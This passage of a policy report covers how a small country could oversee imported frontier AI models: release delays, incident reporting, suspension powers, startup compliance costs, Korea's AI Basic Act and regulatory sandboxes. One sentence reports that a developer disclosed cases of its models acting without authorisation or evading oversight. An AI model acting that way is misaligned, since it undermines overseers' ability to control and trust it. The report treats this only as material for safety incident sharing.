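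#### What developers have withheld so far

The best evidence on Reynolds' fear comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7%. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data-protection law. They found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any of them, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models were not yet enforceable.

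Regulation delays products, but it had little effect on access to the best models. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European companies could use the model through its API from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

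This is only limited reassurance for a small country, because developers have much more to lose in the EU. If 3% of a country's one million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, the developer earns $7.2 million a year there. A $24,000 review fee and a few days spent sending existing documents wouldn't be a good reason to leave. But a three-month delay could cost the developer up to $1.8 million in revenue, and a demand for the source code might lead it to withhold the model altogether. The developer will also consider precedent. If 100 countries each asked for a different $200,000 study, the total would be $20 million, whereas they could all accept the same report at little extra cost.

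The largest loss of access in 2026 came from a US order in June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not from small countries' laws. The order cut off users everywhere because, as Brookings explains, Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time. Countries with no AI rules lost access at the same time as the EU. GovAI suggests that American national-security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

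Light rules can't protect a country from a foreign government's order, but preparation can reduce the harm. Leicht separates three dangers for importers: higher prices, reduced supply and a complete cutoff. A hospital can prepare for all of them by keeping its data and software compatible with a second developer's model. It could also keep a tested open-weight model on its own machines for essential tasks, although that model would probably be less capable.

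### Reporting incidents and suspending a model

An office that can get a hosted model suspended within a day of a problem can reasonably accept one before release with a few open questions, but without that power, every open question is a reason to refuse. The office has to arrange this power before launch, while the developer still wants its acceptance. It should accept a model only if the developer names a contact who answers within 24 hours and agrees to switch the model off for the country's customers when ordered to.

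The office would learn from incident reports when to use the power. A fixed deadline matters because a company that is still investigating can always find a reason to wait for more facts. Existing deadlines run from 24 hours for imminent danger in California to 15 days for some harms in the EU. A small state could ask for a one-page notice within 72 hours of discovery, as Vietnam does for urgent incidents. The notice would include the model version, what happened and whether it is still happening. A fuller account could follow in two weeks. If a developer gives another regulator a report about the same model, it should also have to send that report to the office within a day, at least where confidentiality rules allow.

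Local deployers need the same reporting duty. If a bank's chatbot starts showing customers each other's balances, the bank will know before the developer does, and the bank's regulator can punish it for failing to report the problem.

Britain doesn't yet have mandatory incident reporting or a power to restrict or halt deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists their absence among ten gaps in the country's framework.

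A suspension power also needs limits, or companies will fear that a minister can switch off a product over an embarrassing answer. The law could allow suspension when a model has caused serious harm or probably will within days, or when the developer has hidden an incident or changed the model without telling the office. An order might last 14 days, with one extension if the reasons are given in writing, and then lapse. It should cover no more of the product than necessary. With Grok, that would have meant only the image tool, if X could disable it separately.

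The developer and any hospital or business that relies on the model should be able to appeal the suspension. A panel could hear the case within five working days, because people already depend on the model. Appeals against refusing a new model can be slower. The suspension would stay in force during the appeal, except for uses where stopping suddenly would be dangerous. The order should also state the test for restoring access. Malaysia's regulator asked for "effective safeguards", so X had to guess what would be enough and the public had no way to check the result.

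The office should send the order to the developer first, then to cloud resellers and app stores if the developer doesn't act. Network blocking is a last resort, since it lets some traffic through and can cut off unrelated services that share the same servers.

The office cannot recall an open-weight model once its weights are published. It can order ministries and banks to stop using the model, and local hosting companies to stop running it for customers. It can also ask download sites to remove the files, but copies already downloaded will keep working. A small state will usually depend on the developer's own government to check such a model before publication. After publication, other countries can help most by warning each other about how people are misusing it.

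### Singapore's proposal for shared reports

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for such warnings on 28 October 2026, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes the plan. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then look for a secure way to collect and exchange it. They would consider a wider system only after learning what works. Wong wants small groups of countries from different regions to lead the practical work.

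Wong compared the scheme to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He noted that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but users also run into serious failures. Many of these failures cause no harm and so fall outside existing reporting rules.

Small countries have the most to gain from sharing incident reports, because they see too few incidents to notice a pattern. Suppose that a model fails dangerously once a month for every 50 million users. A country with 500,000 users would see about one case every eight years, but a group of countries with 500 million users would see ten a month. With the group's reports, the small country could warn its hospitals about a failure it had never experienced.

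The pilot is still a proposal, and its designers will have to decide whether regulators can use the reports to punish people. Aviation schemes often protect those who report their own mistakes, because pilots who expect a penalty keep quiet. An AI scheme could protect those who report near misses while still penalising companies that hide serious harm. It could start with material that developers already publish. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight, and released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour.

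## What oversight costs domestic startups and how to reduce it

A frontier developer can easily pay a $24,000 review fee and submit documents it has already written. A domestic startup with ten employees may have neither the money nor the documents. Oversight can hurt such a company in four ways. It may have to pay for paperwork and testing, and it may have to wait before it can sell. If it doesn't know whether the rules cover it, it may pay lawyers or postpone the product. It may also lose the foreign model its product runs on, because the regulator rejects the model or the developer stays out of the country.

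A company that trains its own model has to test it and wait for the review before release. A company that builds software on a hosted model should have little to test, but it could go out of business if it loses access to that model.

### A three-month wait

Suppose a startup has finished its product and spends $150,000 a month on salaries, rent and computing. Waiting three months for permission to sell costs it $450,000, not counting fees. The table also uses a starting bank balance of $1.8 million and no income until launch.

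| Wait | Spending during the wait | Share of the company's cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $150,000 | 8% |
| 3 months | $450,000 | 25% |
| 5 months | $750,000 | 42% |

The company wastes the full $450,000 only if its staff have nothing useful to do in the meantime. If half their work goes into the next version, the loss is closer to $225,000. But neither figure includes lost sales or customers who sign with a competitor.

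Even at $225,000, the wait costs a startup more than nine times as much as a $24,000 fee, so a government that wants to help startups should prioritize shortening the wait over cutting the fee. A senior reviewer at Britain's AI Security Institute earns about $150,000 a year in base pay, as much as this startup spends in a month. Hiring a fourth reviewer would probably be worthwhile if it shortened the wait by a month for each of two such companies.

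A startup that sells a product built on last year's model can keep selling it while officials review the new one. Delay hurts more when the product needs an ability only the new model has. One slow review can then hold up every local company that planned to use that model.

### Investment after Europe's privacy law

Few countries have required reviews of AI models before release for long enough to show how the reviews affect startups. Economists have better data on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable in May 2018 and covers nearly every company that handles Europeans' personal data.

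*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses investment records from 2014 to 2019. It compares the change in EU deals after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 with the change in American deals, so that a worldwide boom or slump would not look like an effect of the law. The monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by about 13%, but that fall was not statistically significant. The effects were stronger for new companies and those that depended on data. American investors also became more likely to join deals alongside Europeans, usually with a European in the lead, which made up for part of the loss.

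The revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) adds a comparison between industries that rely more and less on data. In the more affected European industries, financing rounds with American but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms. An earlier study by some of the same economists found 26.1% fewer monthly deals in EU ventures, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. The Data Catalyst Institute, which studies the data economy, supported two of the economists behind the April 2025 version. It also helped fund the earlier study, which first appeared as *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018).

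Some companies left the market. In a 2022 paper, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit, and that launches of new apps fell by half after it took effect. Some of the apps that left presumably handled personal data carelessly, and the law was partly meant to remove those.

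A requirement that covered only frontier models would directly affect far fewer startups than the GDPR did, so these figures probably overstate the effect it would have. But the GDPR did not make companies wait for permission, so the figures don't measure the effect of that kind of delay. The finding about foreign investors is the most worrying for a small state, because investors find it harder to judge an uncertain law from another continent. A country of one million people may have few local investors able to lead investments when foreign investors leave.

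*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from patent applications. It finds no absolute fall in EU patenting after the GDPR or the AI Act. EU patents in computer security and cryptography grew by 23% after the GDPR, compared with 47% in the United States. Patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which the paper treats as higher quality, grew faster in the EU, by 71% compared with 44% in the United States.

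EU patents in AI also grew faster than American ones, but the "after" period for that comparison is a single year, 2021, when the Commission had just proposed the AI Act. Companies did not yet have to comply with the Act, so the result can't show what compliance costs. Patents are also a poor measure of startups, because many startups never apply for one.

### Estimates for the EU AI Act

Cost estimates for the AI Act range from about €9,000 to several hundred thousand euros, partly because they measure different things. The European Commission published an estimate with the draft law in 2021, and the Center for Data Innovation published a much higher one that year. The center is a think tank within ITIF, which receives money from technology companies.

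The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute later interviewed 23 AI providers in the EU, according to *Making digital regulation work*. The providers included Helsing and Mistral. The institute's parent, the venture capital firm General Catalyst, has invested in both. The study's cost figure below comes from the references in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry argument against the Act.

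| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | €9,000–14,500 | Compliance and checks for one average high-risk system, priced at €170,000 |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | Up to €400,000 | A company with €10 million in turnover that deploys a high-risk system |
| German AI Association and General Catalyst Institute, 2025 | €300,000 a year | Certification (over €200,000) and staff (€100,000) |

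The Center for Data Innovation also put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that the Commission had paid to study the costs, defended their work and replied that the Center had misused their figures. They said the high costs applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and that many companies already did part of the required work.

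The cost to startups depends a good deal on how many AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission assumed 5% to 15%. In a survey of 113 EU startups published by the German AI Association, the figure was 33% to 50%. The startups were judging their own products against a draft of the law, and lawmakers later added exceptions, so the true share may well lie between the two estimates.

These estimates mainly concern sensitive uses such as recruitment software. A small state could spare most of its startups these costs by checking only frontier models instead of copying the whole AI Act.

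Surveys of delay are weaker evidence than records of what companies did. In October 2025, nearly 60% of small European technology companies told the trade group ACT that regulation had delayed their products, as did 44% of small American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The gap of about 16 points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60% figure, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

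According to The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, 60% of EU and British companies also reported delayed access to frontier models. GovAI's records show that developers delayed or withheld only 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Both can be true, because one late release affects thousands of companies. But some of the complaints concern products other than frontier models. One of the association's EU members, quoted in its full report, was waiting for Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the association's funding.

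Losing a model completely would be more serious than getting it late. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that after generative AI spread, startup formation was 20% higher in industries whose tasks are more exposed to it than in less exposed ones. The growth reached regions with little venture capital and few specialised workers, conditions found in many small countries. The 20% does not measure what a country would lose by refusing one model, since startups could often switch to another.

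### Korean startups and the grace period

Seven weeks before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, Startup Alliance, a group that promotes Korean startups, published a survey of 101 AI startups. According to Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*, 98% had no system for complying. The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) reports that 48.5% did not know the law well and were unprepared, and another 48.5% knew about it but were poorly prepared. An industry official told the newspaper that strict rules would encourage companies to launch abroad.

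The survey measured readiness before the rules were final, so it can't show what compliance cost or whether anyone left. Its results do fit other reports from the time. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reported that most startups had no in-house lawyer and that those that took the law seriously were visiting law firms for advice.

The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), according to Cooley. The startup in the earlier example spends that much in about four days, so the fine was probably never the main worry. The ministry can also order a company to suspend an unsafe service, which could cost far more.

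Companies were still confused months later, even though the ministry had published detailed guidelines. Its help desk had received 461 online inquiries by late September, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 concerned transparency duties, such as labelling AI output, and 117 asked whether a system counted as "high-impact". These inquiries are better evidence of uncertainty than an opinion survey, because they come from companies that have a product to sell and couldn't resolve the question themselves.

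In October a business federation requested 19 changes to the law and objected that it applied the same rules to AI used only inside a company as to customer services (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). In November a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee said it was still unclear who had which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

The grace period ends in January 2027, and the Korea Enterprises Federation has asked for an extension because some detailed standards are still not final (김, 2026, *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"…중소·스타트업도 "준비 안 됐다"*). The request has a reasonable basis, even though employers' groups usually want more time. A grace period removes the threat of a fine but doesn't clarify what a company must do. Officials could have used the year better by publishing decisions on real products from the first month.

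### When rules help small companies

A bank that buys software from an unknown startup has to show its regulator that the product is safe. If each bank sends a different questionnaire and the startup needs 20 hours to answer each one, approaching ten banks takes 200 hours. If all the banks accept one standard file that takes 40 hours to prepare, the startup saves 160 hours, or about a month of one person's work. The startup could also attach the reviewing office's published decision on the underlying model instead of paying for its own tests.

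*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, provides some support. Staff in several studies described compliance as a prerequisite for operating in regulated markets, and used this argument to get funding for safety work. The argument worked best in organisations that already had legal and compliance departments, which most startups lack. The research concerns budgets inside companies, so it does not show that compliant startups sold more.

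Government purchasing could provide the missing sales. Since 21 July 2026, an amendment to Korea's AI law has directed public bodies to give AI products priority consideration in their purchasing, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). A startup has more reason to prepare a safety file if a ministry might become its customer.

Rules can also assign safety work to the company best able to do it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which one provider sells an AI model to firms that build on it. The more the provider invests in safety, the less each firm has to add to reach the level it wants. In this analysis, requiring a minimum investment from the provider does not reduce total safety investment unless the requirement is so strict that the provider leaves the market. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement, which a small state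 can't provide, but the risk of driving the provider away is especially relevant to small states.

### Remedies and how they fail

Exempting small companies is the most obvious relief, but some will stay small to keep the exemption. French labour law imposes extra duties once a company has 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many French companies just below that size. As with relief for small toy makers, the exemption should cover paperwork but not the most dangerous acts, such as publishing a model without its safeguards.

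Putting duties on a model's developer helps startups that build on the model. Korean law requires AI businesses to label generated content, but often only the model's developer can add an invisible watermark. A bill now in committee would divide the labelling duties between developers and the businesses that use their models. This approach fails if a foreign developer ignores the duty or leaves the market, and it doesn't help startups that train their own models.

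A review deadline limits what delay costs startups, but it can also make reviewers careless. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) just before its review deadlines were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, though the FDA disputed their data.

When a local product is built on a hosted model that the office has already accepted, it is reasonable to treat the product as approved unless the office objects within a set period, perhaps ten working days, because officials can suspend the product later. The same rule would be too dangerous for an open-weight model, because officials cannot recall the weights once they are released.

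Fee waivers are easy to administer. The FDA, for example, waives the application fee for a small company's first drug. It includes employees of affiliated companies when it measures a company's size, so a large company can't avoid the fee by applying through a small subsidiary. But a waiver does little for a startup that loses much more from the wait than it would from the fee. If the office depends on fees, waivers also reduce its ability to review applications quickly.

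Standard forms save legal fees if they are short. Burges Salmon's *EU AI Act* reports that startups have asked for templates, worked examples and binding answers to specific questions about the AI Act. These have to be written in time, and by October 2025 European standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 planned AI standards, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*. The alliance was arguing for a delay, which the EU later granted for high-risk uses. A small state could start with a four-page form on which startups state which model the product uses, what they changed, what the product can do without a person's approval, and whom to call when it fails.

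Startups can also share the cost of testing. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. A shared testing facility can develop a queue, and its work is wasted if banks insist on repeating the tests. The government should ask the banks what evidence they would accept before funding a facility.

#### Advance rulings

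With an advance ruling, a company can find out before launch whether a rule covers its product. Tax authorities in many countries already issue such rulings. If India had offered them under its March 2024 advisory, a founder could have asked whether a chatbot counted as "under-tested" and received an answer that bound the ministry.

Korea's help desk received 461 inquiries in about eight months, in a country of about 52 million people. At the same rate per head, a country of one million would get about nine. Even at ten times that rate, an office that spent two hours on each inquiry would need about 180 hours over eight months. It could aim to answer within ten working days.

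A ruling protects the company only while the facts stay the same, and AI products change often. The office should list the changes that would end a ruling's protection, such as switching to a different model or letting the product make payments without approval. Officials may also decide that every doubtful product is covered by the rules, because nobody will blame them for caution. Publishing anonymised rulings would reveal this habit and save the next company from asking the same question.

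### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time under supervision and relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016. It accepted 50 of the 146 applications in its first two rounds and gave each accepted company a case officer.

A 2020 study by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, published by the Bank for International Settlements, found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the British sandbox than those that did not enter. Their probability of raising any capital rose by half. Some of this may be because the regulator chose promising companies. Investors may also treat admission as a sign of quality, in which case some of the money could otherwise have gone to companies outside the sandbox.

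The case officers would be the hard part to copy. If each trial takes an official one day a week, five trials would occupy one of an office's three reviewers full-time. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies capacity, coordination and attractiveness to companies as the three challenges for Europe's AI sandboxes. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, Spain was the only one of the 27 EU member states with a sandbox ready by May 2025, and it was not yet fully tested.

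Vietnam has a sandbox for domestic generative AI, under a decree that took effect on 1 May 2026. *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox*, in Viet Nam News, reports the terms as a science ministry official explained them in October. Depending on the case, a company applies to a provincial government, a ministry or the Ministry of Public Security, which must decide within a set time. If the authority agrees, it issues a certificate that sets the trial's location, length and scale, the safety and data-protection requirements, and the circumstances in which officials can stop the trial. The certificate also lists the legal requirements that the authority has waived or reduced.

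Vietnam's science and innovation law gives sandbox participants some protection from civil, criminal and administrative liability, but they must stay within the approved conditions. Completing the trial does not give a company the right to deploy its product. This is sensible, since a trial may go badly, but a startup could spend months in the sandbox and then have to wait again for permission to deploy.

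A smaller state could reduce that risk by accepting the trial's results as evidence in the later application and promising a decision within 20 working days of the trial's end. It should also send all applicants to one office. It should say whether a local product built on a foreign model counts as domestic, because otherwise most of its startups will not know whether they can apply.

A trial with 500 users can show whether a tax assistant gives bad advice or leaks personal data, but it is very unlikely to show whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power company. The office would still need an outside evaluation of the model for that.
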